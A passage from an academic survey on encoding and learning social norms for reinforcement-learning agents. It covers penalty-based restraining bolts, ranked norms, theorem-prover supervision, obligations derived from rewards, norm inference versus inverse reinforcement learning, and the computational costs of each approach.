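Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the pacifist merchant, using penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for refusing to hand over the goods. The merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and stayed out of the second, although going through it would have yielded more resources. They note that without the resets, the merchant would have gone through the second area too, because it would have incurred the penalty either way.

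The main duty's penalty of 5 points is surprisingly small, probably in part because the second duty, to hand over the goods, also discourages the merchant from entering dangerous areas. If the merchant enters one, it loses everything it is carrying to the bandits, so it loses much more than 5 points. If a designer removed the second duty, a penalty of 5 might no longer keep the merchant out.

### Ranked norms and computed penalties

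The 2024 penalties were set by trial and error. A year later, Neufeld and colleagues calculated them instead. In their *ordered* normative restraining bolt, the designer only ranks the norms. Each norm is a separate objective, measured by the number of times the agent breaks it, and the agent learns one Q-function for each norm and one for its task. It picks the action with the highest weighted sum of these Q-values. The weights come from convex hull value iteration, followed by a linear program that finds the smallest penalties under which the desired policy outperforms all others.

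They prove four theorems:

- A *maximally compliant* policy does as well as possible on every norm at once, from every state. Any such policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm.
- A maximally compliant policy exists if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms.
- If the norms have a strict ranking, there is always a policy that minimises violations of the highest norm, then minimises violations of the second among the policies that remain, and so on.
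- Any policy that is optimal under the computed weights is a ranked policy of this kind.

The condition in the second theorem rules out dilemmas such as Ada's choice between the circus and the meeting. The third theorem needs no such condition, because a ranking of the duties settles the dilemma in advance. The method therefore handles Ada's case only if someone decides which duty takes priority. Neufeld and colleagues mention that the framework can be extended to some partial orders.

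Because the first theorem uses discounting, later violations count for less, as they do in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. This gives the agent a reason to delay a violation it cannot avoid.

The calculation also weakens one reason for using a bolt, which is that the agent can learn without a model of its environment. Convex hull value iteration averages over possible next states, so it needs the transition probabilities. A designer who has them could plan directly, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do. In an unfamiliar environment, the designer would have to estimate the probabilities first or go back to choosing penalties by hand.

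The first case study is the earlier example in which reaching the market before sunset outranks keeping out of dangerous areas. With both norms and the computed weights, the merchant crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of the other, even though the route through the other had more resources. With only the norm against dangerous areas, it circled near its home until the episode timed out. So penalties can also lead to stalling when staying at home is the surest way to obey a prohibition. In both papers' tests of the pacifist norms, a game setting forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market.

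The second case study returned to those pacifist norms. The computed weights were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to hand over the goods. The penalties chosen by hand in 2024, 5 and 120, were a little less than twice as large. A margin of that size may be sensible, since a learning agent's estimates are never exact and the fourth theorem applies only to an optimal policy.

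### Changing the norms after training

An agent with a single reward has to train again when a norm changes. With one Q-function per norm, the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero and restore it later. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but doesn't have to repeat the convex hull value iteration, which takes most of the computing time.

Neufeld and colleagues tried this with a ban on extracting wood and a permission that let a merchant with no wood extract some after 15 time steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and obeyed the ban from then on. The computed penalty was 88.1, and the reward for the exception was the same amount.

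None of the four theorems covers such changes, which may cause problems because the Q-functions estimate what will happen if the agent takes an action now and then goes on behaving as it did under the old norms. If the designer lifts the ban on extracting wood, the estimate for walking towards a tree is still based on the merchant leaving the tree alone when it gets there. The merchant might then take wood from trees on its route but not make a detour to reach one. Also, the designer can only add a norm if the agent has already learned a Q-function for it, so the agent has to learn again for a norm that nobody thought of during training.

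### Penalties from a theorem prover

With a restraining bolt, the designer must write a formula for every violation, which is hard when norms depend on one another. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives an example from driving. Cars must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. To apply these rules, an agent also needs to know that turning right counts as proceeding and that, for instance, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. These "counts as" rules are called *constitutive norms*.

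Neufeld used the normative supervisor during training to check each action the agent took. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic works out whether the norms forbid the action, and if they do, the agent receives a fixed penalty on a separate objective. One version of the agent combines this objective with the task objective by linear weighting. Another finds the actions with the best estimated value on the norm objective and uses the task objective only to choose among them.

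A theorem in the paper states that the size of the penalty is irrelevant. This is true when the norms have strict priority, because doubling the penalty doubles every policy's total penalty, so the policies with the lowest total stay the same. But under linear weighting, the agent responds to the penalty multiplied by its weight, so the designer still has to find a large enough weight.

The first tests used a small version of Pac-Man with a five-by-three grid and one ghost. Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent, and constitutive norms established that eating the ghost counted as eating a person, which was not benevolent. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games:

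| Agent | Supervisor also active during the test? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty in training | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalty in training | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No penalty in training | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalty in training | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Both ways of combining the objectives gave the same results. The penalty alone reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about five sixths, but the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. The supervisor alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts but made it play much worse, because the learned policy did not account for the norm. Using the penalty and the supervisor together gave the most wins and the highest score.

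A larger maze with two ghosts had too many states to list, so the agent estimated its returns from a few features, such as how many ghosts were nearby. With linear weighting, the penalised agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 for an ordinary agent with the supervisor and 21 for a penalised agent with the supervisor. The difference between 34 and 43 could easily be due to chance. With strict priority for the norm, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not eat any ghosts. Strict priority may be much less useful when an agent has to estimate its returns from features.

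When Neufeld then gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts in the larger maze, the penalised agent did not act on it. The feature that counted nearby ghosts did not record their colour, so the agent could not learn to treat blue and orange ghosts differently. Separate features for the two colours solved the problem. The logic had represented the permission correctly, but a learned policy can only act on distinctions that its state description contains.

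### Counting violations

Neufeld acknowledges two limits of the theorem-prover method. When one norm defeats another, the agent incurs no penalty for breaking the weaker one. That seems right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but it also gives the agent no reason to avoid causing such a conflict.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more serious limit. Suppose an agent ought to do *a* and, if it doesn't, it ought to do *b*. If *a* is unavailable and the agent must choose between *b* and *c*, both actions break the first duty, so both have the same penalty. A pacifist merchant trained with these penalties avoided the second dangerous area, but it fought the bandits in the first because fighting and handing over its goods were equally bad on the norm objective, and fighting was better for trade.

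A later fix counts how many norms each action breaks. The agent still looks first for actions with the lowest expected long-run penalty. Among those, it picks the ones that break the fewest norms at the current step, and only then considers its task. Fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one, so the merchant hands them over. On another map, the merchant entered the second dangerous area because avoiding it would have meant passing through two more and breaking the norm more times in all.

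But the count only breaks ties. The long-run penalty is the same for a step that breaks three norms as for a step that breaks one, so an agent would choose one future step with three violations over two steps, equally far away, with one violation each. Violations also have no weights, and the task can never take precedence over the norms, however urgent it is. In their 2024 comparison with restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues add that the theorem-prover approach requires a lot of computation and neglects temporal norms, such as returning a key before closing time.

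### Deriving obligations from the reward

The methods so far turn norms into penalties. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) instead derives an agent's obligations from its reward. It uses one of the *stit* logics, short for "sees to it that". An agent sees to it that A if its choice guarantees A regardless of chance. It *ought* to see to it that A if every policy that maximises its expected return guarantees A. A may be a statement about probability, such as "the chance of ever flying over the playground is at most 25 percent".

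A computer can check whether an agent in a known MDP has such an obligation:

1. It finds a policy that maximises the expected return.
2. It removes every action that the policy doesn't use, which leaves a system that involves chance but no choices.
3. It checks whether A is true of that system, using existing software for probabilistic logic.

In the example, a drone carries hazardous medical material across a windy city. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise sends the drone in a different direction. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else, so its best policy is to take the shortest route, where it has a high risk of flying over a playground. The designers want it to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

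Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then change the policy without changing the reward. They calculate how a small change in the probability of each action would affect both the chance of avoiding the playground and the expected return. While the chance of avoiding the playground is below the required 0.75, the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise it. Once the policy meets the requirement, the algorithm adjusts it to increase the return.

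With the alternating method, the chance of avoiding the playground settled around 0.75 and the expected return was almost 120, compared with 142 for the unrestricted policy. When the drone followed the average of the two directions instead, it was almost certain to avoid the playground, but the return fell below 110. The alternating method therefore stays close to the designers' required minimum. Whether that is good depends on whether they chose 0.75 carefully or entered it only because the method needed a value.

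Another experiment used 24 random grids in which the agent had to discover the rewards as it went. It was obliged to avoid coins, which were worth 5 points each, with a probability of at least 0.75. During training, a filter blocked actions that would break the obligation. On average, the learned policy's probability of avoiding the coins levelled off below 0.75. An agent that had the filter but trained only on reward did much worse. Without the filter, its policy would have avoided the coins less than 20 percent of the time.

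Conditional obligations are again difficult. In a further test, the drone was allowed to fly over the playground if it first had its cargo checked at a checkpoint. The formula stated that if the probability of flying over the playground is at least 0.75, then the probability of visiting the checkpoint is at least 0.9. A drone that flies over the playground 74 percent of the time and never visits the checkpoint satisfies this formula, because the "if" part is false. The formula relates two probabilities across all flights and doesn't require a check before any particular flight.

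The algorithm chose a policy that avoided the playground, with an expected return of nearly 120. The policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected return of less than 40. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that their policies have no memory, so the drone could not switch to the faster route after its check. Adding an automaton state for "checked", as a restraining bolt does, would solve this.

### Can such an obligation criticise the reward?

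Under this definition alone, an obligation can't conflict with the optimal policy. If the optimal policy takes the drone over the playground, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground. In the simulated shop of Arnold and colleagues, an agent with a 10 percent chance of being caught earns more reward by stealing the trinket than by buying it, so under this definition it ought to steal. The definition also produces obligations nobody intended. For example, if the best route to the hospital is certain to pass a bakery, the drone ought to pass the bakery.

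Only an agent that is still learning, or that fails to maximise its return, can break an obligation of this kind. The norm therefore describes what a reward-maximising agent does, although it was meant to restrain that agent.

The check is still useful if the formula comes from somewhere else. If the designers write down that the drone ought to avoid the playground and the check finds no such obligation, they learn that their reward doesn't produce the behaviour they wanted. But they are judging the reward by a requirement they held before they ran the check. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas likewise treat ethical obligations as non-negotiable when they change the policy. The new policy no longer maximises the return, so the obligation it satisfies still doesn't follow from the drone's reward.

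Makarova and Abbas address this by distinguishing an explicit reward, which represents the agent's mission, from an implicit reward, which belongs to the obligation. The drone's duty to avoid the playground is then what an agent would do if it maximised the implicit reward, and this duty can conflict with the mission. This makes criticism possible again, but nobody writes the implicit reward down. Their algorithm uses only the formula, so the implicit reward explains why the formula counts as an obligation but doesn't help anyone decide which formulas to adopt.

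### What survives as a penalty

Penalties keep much of what made logic attractive. The designer can still write a norm that depends on past events as a formula and let the automaton determine what the agent must remember. Each norm also has its own automaton, so a log of their violations would show which norm the agent broke and when, which a single combined reward cannot.

Reasoning about the norms themselves is harder to reproduce with rewards. Under the fictional Privacy Act, anyone permitted to collect personal information was also permitted to collect medical information. A restraining bolt has no rule for deriving one permission from another, so the designer has to work out the consequences and write a violation formula or exception for each. The theorem prover can derive these consequences, but the agent receives only the resulting penalties. After training, the agent's estimates show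 that an action is likely to lead to violations, but they don't show which rule forbids it or what would make it permissible.

A prohibition also becomes less certain. Despite a penalty for breaking the norm "Do not eat ghosts", the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games in the small maze. A larger penalty would not necessarily have helped, because an agent that gave the norm strict priority ate just as many. The rate fell to one ghost in a thousand games only when the supervisor kept applying the original rules during play.

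## Learning norms from behaviour as rewards or as formulas

So far the designer has known the norms and only had to encode them. Kasenberg argues that a robot should also be able to learn norms, because people may have too many to program in advance and because norms differ between cultures and change over time. One way to learn them is to watch what people do.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and norm inference both start from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions in an MDP whose reward is unknown. In IRL, the learner, or apprentice, looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations close to optimal, while in norm inference it looks for a logical formula that the demonstrator seems to be trying to satisfy. The learner then plans with the reward function or formula it has found.

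Both methods have to avoid trivial answers. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, and every possible run satisfies a formula like G(p ∨ ¬p). A useful reward function or formula has to fit the demonstrations better than it fits other behaviour.

### Scoring a formula

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, score a formula φ by

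Viol(φ, demonstrator) − Viol(φ, random agent)

where Viol is the expected violation cost, the discounted number of time steps that one must delete to make a run satisfy φ. The lower the score, the better. For example, suppose a demonstrator always keeps quiet, a random agent speaks half the time, and the discount factor is 0.99. The formula "always be quiet" costs the demonstrator 0 and the random agent 50, so it scores −50. The trivial formula costs both of them nothing and scores 0. An impossible formula costs both of them 100 and also scores 0.

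A long formula can fit chance details of a few demonstrations, so the second objective is to keep the number of symbols low. Kasenberg and Scheutz score each formula on the two objectives separately and keep every formula that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other formula in the run is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The designer then chooses among these formulas.

The search uses genetic programming, which treats formulas as trees of symbols, swaps branches between good formulas, makes random changes and keeps the best results. Each run had a population of 100 formulas and lasted 50 generations, and the search covered only formulas that begin with G.

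In one test, an agent could try to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success. The demonstrator followed the norm "always be in the good state", so it tried at every step. When Kasenberg and Scheutz scored formulas by the states the demonstrator reached, the correct norm was Pareto efficient in only 2 of 20 runs. Most runs returned an impossible formula, which scored practically the same as the correct norm because the demonstrator's states looked much like a random agent's. When they scored formulas by the actions the demonstrator chose, all 20 runs found the correct norm. The action-based score therefore partly reflects what an agent was trying to do, which matters when people assign blame.

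The second test involved a vacuum robot whose norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never returned this formula. In all 20 runs it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again", and the latter was shorter than the true formula and explained the behaviour better. The difference hardly matters in that room because no new dirt appears, but a robot that had learned "clean again and again" could leave a mess for weeks in a house where people keep making messes.

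Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could express both norms and that IRL would probably find such a function faster. They meant the tests to show that norm inference can work, not that it is better than IRL.

### The consent experiment

In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by simulating a care robot that should give care if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. At each step the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The state records whether the person has just given consent, withdrawn it or done neither, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, which makes six states.

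In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm as a formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then learned a reward from them, and the resulting policy ran for another 30 episodes of 30 steps. In every trial, the policy chose the wrong action in 30 to 70 percent of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of memory, since the state doesn't record the person's current preference.

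However, the state does contain enough memory, because it records what the robot did last. A stationary policy can follow the norm perfectly:

- If the person has just given consent, give care.
- If the person has just withdrawn it, do not.
- If there is no signal, do the same as at the previous step.

A reward of 1 for each choice that follows these rules, and 0 for each choice that does not, makes this policy optimal. This reward is Markov in the sense that Kasenberg and colleagues define in the same paper.

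The failure more likely occurred because the IRL algorithm had one feature per state, so it could learn only a single reward for each state. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records care, not the person's signals. The same action therefore leads to more valuable states from all six states, and the best policy is always to give care or never to give it, unless both actions are equally good. A robot that always does the same thing is wrong about half the time, which fits the reported range.

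So the experiment shows that a reward for states alone cannot express this norm, but it does not show that no Markov reward can. The 2017 waiter example is better evidence for that broader claim, although adding memory to the state solves that example too.

Kasenberg and colleagues also did not run norm inference on the consent task. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. Their formula for the norm has 15 symbols, whereas none of the formulas reported from the 2017 tests had more than five.

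### Inferring norms that aren't there

The other experiment did the reverse, testing norm inference on behaviour guided by rewards. In a four-by-four grid, Kasenberg and colleagues gave each cell a random reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A demonstrator that knew the rewards produced 30 runs of 30 steps, and each move had a 20 percent chance of not going as intended. Norm inference then searched for formulas, using one proposition for each cell, and an apprentice followed each Pareto-efficient formula that the search found. Over 50 trials, the apprentice often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator, although it never saw the rewards.

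They present this as a plot and give no average or success rate. The test is also fairly easy, because when each cell has a fixed reward, the best plan is often to go to a valuable cell and stay near it. The two-symbol formula "always be in that cell" leads to much the same behaviour.

The paper calls its overall argument a "normative wager". An apprentice may not know whether it is watching an agent that follows norms or one that maximises reward. If IRL fails with the first kind and norm inference does tolerably well with the second, norm inference is the safer choice. But each method ran on a different task, the one its critics would expect to be hard for it, so the experiments don't compare the two directly. The claim that IRL fails with norm-following agents also depends on the choice of features in the consent experiment.

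### Where the propositions come from

Critics could also object that norm inference needs someone to supply the right propositions. An apprentice can't learn a norm about consent if nothing in its vocabulary stands for consent. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but reply that IRL usually needs features too. They add that recent IRL systems learn features from raw sensor data, and that a similar method might discover propositions, though perhaps with less readable formulas.

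The reply puts the two methods on an equal footing in small examples. In the grid, the propositions were just the names of the cells, and in the consent task, the features were the states. But such a vocabulary does not carry over to a new building, where cell 7 might be a corridor and a norm like "never enter cell 7" would be of little use. Generalising to new places was one of the reasons for preferring formulas.

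### The intentional stance

Kasenberg and colleagues interpret the grid result with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* treats it as matter that obeys physical laws. The *design stance* assumes that it works as designed. The *intentional stance* treats it as an agent with beliefs and desires, and can be useful even if it has neither. People often predict a chess program's next move by asking which move it would want to make.

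They argue that norm inference uses a form of the intentional stance. It assumes that the demonstrator has an explicit objective that people can discuss and a memory of what has happened. This assumption can be useful for prediction even when it is false, as it was in the grid.

That is a reasonable defence of using norm inference to predict and copy behaviour, but not of any stronger claim. If the method can find a formula that fits an agent with no norms, finding a formula is not evidence that a norm exists. The argument doesn't clearly favour formulas over rewards either, since IRL also explains behaviour by what the agent seems to want.

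Social robots need to distinguish norms from habits. Suppose everyone in an office leaves by the north door because it is nearer the station. A robot learning from their behaviour could infer the rule "always leave by the north door" and then object when a visitor leaves by another door. The demonstrations don't show whether people are following a rule or doing what is convenient. People usually tell the two apart by what happens when someone does otherwise, such as a complaint or an apology, but neither method treats these reactions as evidence.

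### Learning how much each norm matters

The 2017 method finds one formula and treats it as the demonstrator's only norm. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) instead assume that the apprentice already knows the possible norms, and they infer the norms' relative weights from what the demonstrator does when the norms conflict. The planner that suspends norms for a penalty can then use these weights.

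The algorithm works as follows:

1. It works out which state of the product MDP the demonstrator was in at each step, and treats every action the demonstrator took in a product state as permissible there. The *observed policy* chooses among these actions with equal probability.
2. For a candidate set of weights, it calculates the expected violation cost of each action. It then builds a policy that chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), so that actions with low costs are much more likely. A large β makes this policy close to optimal.
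3. It measures how far apart the two policies are in each state by their *relative entropy*, Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), where P is the observed policy and Q is the candidate. This is zero when they are identical.
4. It adds up these distances along the demonstrator's path, with discounting, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1.

The test used a three-by-three grid in which the agent starts at the bottom left. One norm is always to be in the good cell at the top left, and the other is never to be in the bad cell between the start and the good cell. The agent's route depends on the ratio of the two norms' weights. If the bad-cell norm has less than about 1.82 times the weight of the good-cell norm, the agent goes straight through the bad cell. From there up to 9.5 times, it goes through the centre, and from 9.5 to 14 times, it takes the right-hand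 side. Above 14 times, it doesn't go to the good cell.

Kasenberg and Scheutz picked one pair of weights from each range and recorded ten episodes of ten steps for each. They also gave the apprentice two "distraction" norms that the demonstrator did not have: never to be in the good cell and always to be in the bad one.

| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Demonstrator's route | Recovered weights | Weight on distraction norms |
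|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | right-hand side | 0.082, 0.898 | 0.019 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | ignores the good cell | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, even in cells where the demonstrator had never been. In the fourth, the policy was wrong in some cells. The weight of 0.066 belongs to the norm against being in the good cell, so the apprentice learned a mild duty to stay away from that cell, although the demonstrator had a mild duty to be there. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused the error. But this demonstrator never acted on its duty to be in the good cell, so the recordings contained little evidence of it.

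The learned weights can also be inaccurate when the route is right. In the second case, the true ratio is 3 and the recovered ratio is about 2.1, but both lead through the centre on this map. On a map where the detour becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 2.5, the demonstrator would avoid the bad cell and the apprentice would drive through it. Kasenberg and Scheutz hope that learned weights will help in new conflicts, and note that more varied demonstrations would make the weights more accurate. The demonstrators in this test came from their own planner, with the same definition of violation cost. People may not weigh violations by how many time steps they last.

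### When the demonstrators misbehave

An IRL apprentice that watches an agent shoplift in Arnold and colleagues' simulated shop will learn to shoplift too. Arnold and colleagues concede that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem. Norm inference would likewise look for the formula that best explains the thefts.

They argue that IRL makes the mistake harder to correct, because people cannot easily see what the apprentice has learned or persuade it to change. A designer who reads the formula "always leave without paying" will notice that something is wrong, but errors in other formulas would be harder to notice. Suppose the demonstrators are honest and norm inference returns "have the trinket sooner or later". This formula looks harmless, but it gives the apprentice no reason to pay.

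How well a method handles occasional lapses, as opposed to systematic wrongdoing, depends on the details of its algorithm. The action-based score of 2017 and the weight-learning method of 2018 record whether a demonstrator ever took an action in a given state, but not how often. Suppose 100 customers are holding an unpaid trinket, and 99 pay while one walks out. The observed policy then gives equal probability to paying and stealing, so the norm against shoplifting explains the customers' behaviour no better than a random agent's. The state-based score avoids this particular problem because it adds up the violation costs of the individual demonstrations, and only one of the hundred is a theft.

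### Learning the memory as well

In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledged that IRL could learn norms with a temporal structure if some mechanism also learned what to remember. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) provides such a mechanism, an algorithm that infers a reward machine from behaviour without access to any rewards or the machine's states.

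The method looks for pairs of histories that end in the same state of the environment but after which the expert behaves differently. The two histories must have led to different machine states, since otherwise the expert would have no reason to act differently. For example, the waiter's alternating turns in the corridor show that its machine needs at least two states. A solver finds the smallest machine in which the histories in each pair lead to different states, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then infers the rewards.

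Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are always enough to recover a machine that produces the same behaviour, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. In one example, a robot patrols four rooms in order in a 16-cell grid. With four machine states, the bound is 256, but histories of length 6 were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its states.

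Another of their examples is less encouraging. A robot should stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Once it has either succeeded or broken the rule, nothing it does affects its reward, so it acts at random in both cases. An observer therefore can't tell from what the robot does afterwards whether it kept or broke the rule. More than 1,000 four-state machines fit this behaviour.

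The 2025 method still needs the propositions as input. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the propositions too, using only the sequence of cells. In a warehouse task, the robot had to move between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. The version that compared 100 candidate machines at a time found the correct machine and grouped the cells correctly in all 15 trials. In the patrol task, the best version succeeded in 96.6 percent of 30 trials.

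This partly answers the objection about propositions, though for rewards rather than formulas. But the groups of cells have no names. The robot learns that four cells belong together and that the expert avoids them, but a person would have to label them "danger" before the robot could explain its behaviour. Both papers also assume that the learner knows exactly how an optimal expert would act after every history up to some length. Real demonstrations are limited in number and contain mistakes, and the 2026 paper describes the method as a foundation, not a finished tool.

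### Asking instead of watching

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to guess whether a regularity in behaviour is a norm. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) learn LTLf formulas from a teacher who only labels sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable. The learner lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far. It then picks two of them, constructs a sequence that satisfies only one, and asks the teacher to label it. Each answer eliminates one of the two formulas and often many others.

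In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The learner found this formula after 16 labels with a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without one. Roy and Huang tested 36 formulas in all, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the learner compared its current guess with every remaining candidate, it identified all 36. Beyond an initial ten labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more when an environment restricted the possible sequences.

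These numbers are far better than the 2017 results, but the learner gets much more information. A demonstration shows only what somebody did, whereas a teacher can also reject behaviour that nobody would demonstrate. The thief in the shop would not mislead this learner if the teacher labelled the theft unacceptable.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the correct formula and never mislabelled a sequence. Because the learner discards every formula that conflicts with a label, a single wrong label could permanently eliminate the correct formula. Labels from two people who disagree about a norm could have the same effect. The labels also don't indicate how serious a violation is, so an agent that learned several norms this way would still need weights or a ranking to choose between them.

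## What each encoding costs to compute

Using a robot's norms takes effort and computing time, whether a designer writes them or the robot learns them from people. This includes writing the norms down, planning with a known model, learning without one, and checking the norms while the robot acts. Researchers have published few timings, so most of the evidence is worst-case theorems, and the worked examples in this section are new calculations on invented cases.

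### Writing the norms down

Suppose the household robot gets a new exception that lets it talk during a phone call to announce a visitor. In defeasible deontic logic, the designer adds one rule and ranks it above the phone rule. In LTL, the designer must rewrite the condition of every formula the exception affects, which Neufeld and colleagues call tedious but not impossible. With rewards, the designer adds a number that cancels the penalty, then checks that the other numbers still work.

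Neufeld and colleagues think rewards are worse in large environments, where somebody may have to assign numbers to one event after another. That is true if the state is only a list of numbered cells, but if the state records phone calls, a single penalty for speaking during a call covers thousands of states. LTL formulas can be long too. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula needs 100 terms joined by "and" to require that something holds for 100 steps.

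### Planning with a known model

In this example, a robot has 5 actions in a house with 10,000 states. Each norm needs a three-state automaton. For the duty to return a borrowed key before closing time, the states are "no key out", "key out" and "deadline missed".

The product MDP needs a state for every combination of environment state and automaton states, so each norm multiplies the number of states by three. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner also chooses at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm, so each norm doubles the number of actions. Penalties for violations avoid these extra actions but still need the automata. A Markov penalty on the original states adds no states or actions, but it can only express norms that need no memory beyond those states.

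| Encoding | Norms | States | Actions | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov penalties | any number | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Violation penalties with automata | 4 | 810,000 | 5 | 4.05 million |
| Keep or suspend | 4 | 810,000 | 80 | 64.8 million |
| Violation penalties with automata | 10 | 590 million | 5 | 2.95 billion |
| Keep or suspend | 10 | 590 million | 5,120 | 3.02 trillion |

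Value iteration goes through all these pairs repeatedly. At 100 million pairs a second, one pass for ten norms takes about 30 seconds with violation penalties and more than eight hours with keep-or-suspend choices. With a discount factor of 0.99, the planner needs about 460 passes to reduce its initial error by a factor of 100. That takes under four hours in the first case and more than five months in the second.

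Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their method takes exponential time and space and becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms. They tested it on sets of at most four.

These figures are upper limits, because a robot may never reach many of the combinations. In the grid with one forbidden cell, it could reach only nine of the eighteen product states. The third automaton state also needs little work in either method. A penalised agent never stays in "deadline missed", because its automaton resets, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner does not update the values of states from which the robot can no longer satisfy the norms. That leaves two states per norm, or about 10 million product states for ten norms instead of 590 million. An immediate norm, such as keeping quiet during phone calls, leaves only one state, so it adds no memory.

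Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to identify which norms are likely to be relevant. If five of the ten norms mattered only in the kitchen and the other five only in the bedroom, the robot could solve two problems with 2.43 million product states each. But that would require knowing that no kitchen norm ever conflicts with a bedroom norm, and the reason to use this planner is that norms can conflict.

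### Why some formulas need enormous automata

In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Suppose a guard robot hears a set of badge numbers, one bit at a time, and may then admit a single visitor only if the visitor's number was in the set. With four-bit numbers there are 16 possible badges and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets. The automaton needs a different state for each set, because for any two sets there is a visitor the robot should admit in one case and turn away in the other. Five-bit numbers require only a slightly longer formula, but there are 2³² sets, or about 4.3 billion.

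Most social norms do not require a robot to remember so much. Neufeld and colleagues say that the size of the automaton depends mainly on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested, and that it stays manageable for many norms, if not most. The automaton for the duty to return a key is small because the deadline is an event, so it only has to record that a key is out, whether closing time is an hour or a week away.

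Exact delays take more memory. Suppose a door must be open exactly ten steps after every alarm. Several alarms can be pending at once, so the automaton has to record which of the last ten steps had one, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. "Open the door before the next patrol" might serve the same purpose and needs only one bit of memory.

### Learning without a model

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate them from experience. Learning algorithms are usually expected to be *probably approximately correct* (PAC). For any small ε and δ the designer picks, the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

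Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense, in every environment, if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that the first N steps of a run, for some fixed N, always determine whether the run satisfies it. "Keep quiet for the next two steps" is finitary, but "never enter the bedroom" and "return the key sooner or later" are not. Almost every norm discussed so far has the form "always, if this, then that", which is not finitary either.

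Their proof uses two environments that a learner cannot easily tell apart. Suppose a robot in a lobby must press one of two buttons at every step. In one building, each press of the left button has a small probability p of sending the robot to a storeroom permanently, and each press of the right button has the same probability of sending it to a forbidden room permanently. In the other building, the buttons are swapped. In both, a press that does neither leaves the robot in the lobby. The norm is never to enter the forbidden room.

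However small p is, a robot that always presses the wrong button eventually enters the forbidden room with probability 1, and one that always presses the right button never does. Until the robot has seen a button work, it can only guess which one is right. Yang and colleagues show that an algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples when p is 0.1, about 1,600 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the robot does not know p, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every building.

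They also ran several existing learning algorithms on environments like these. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy 90 percent of the time.

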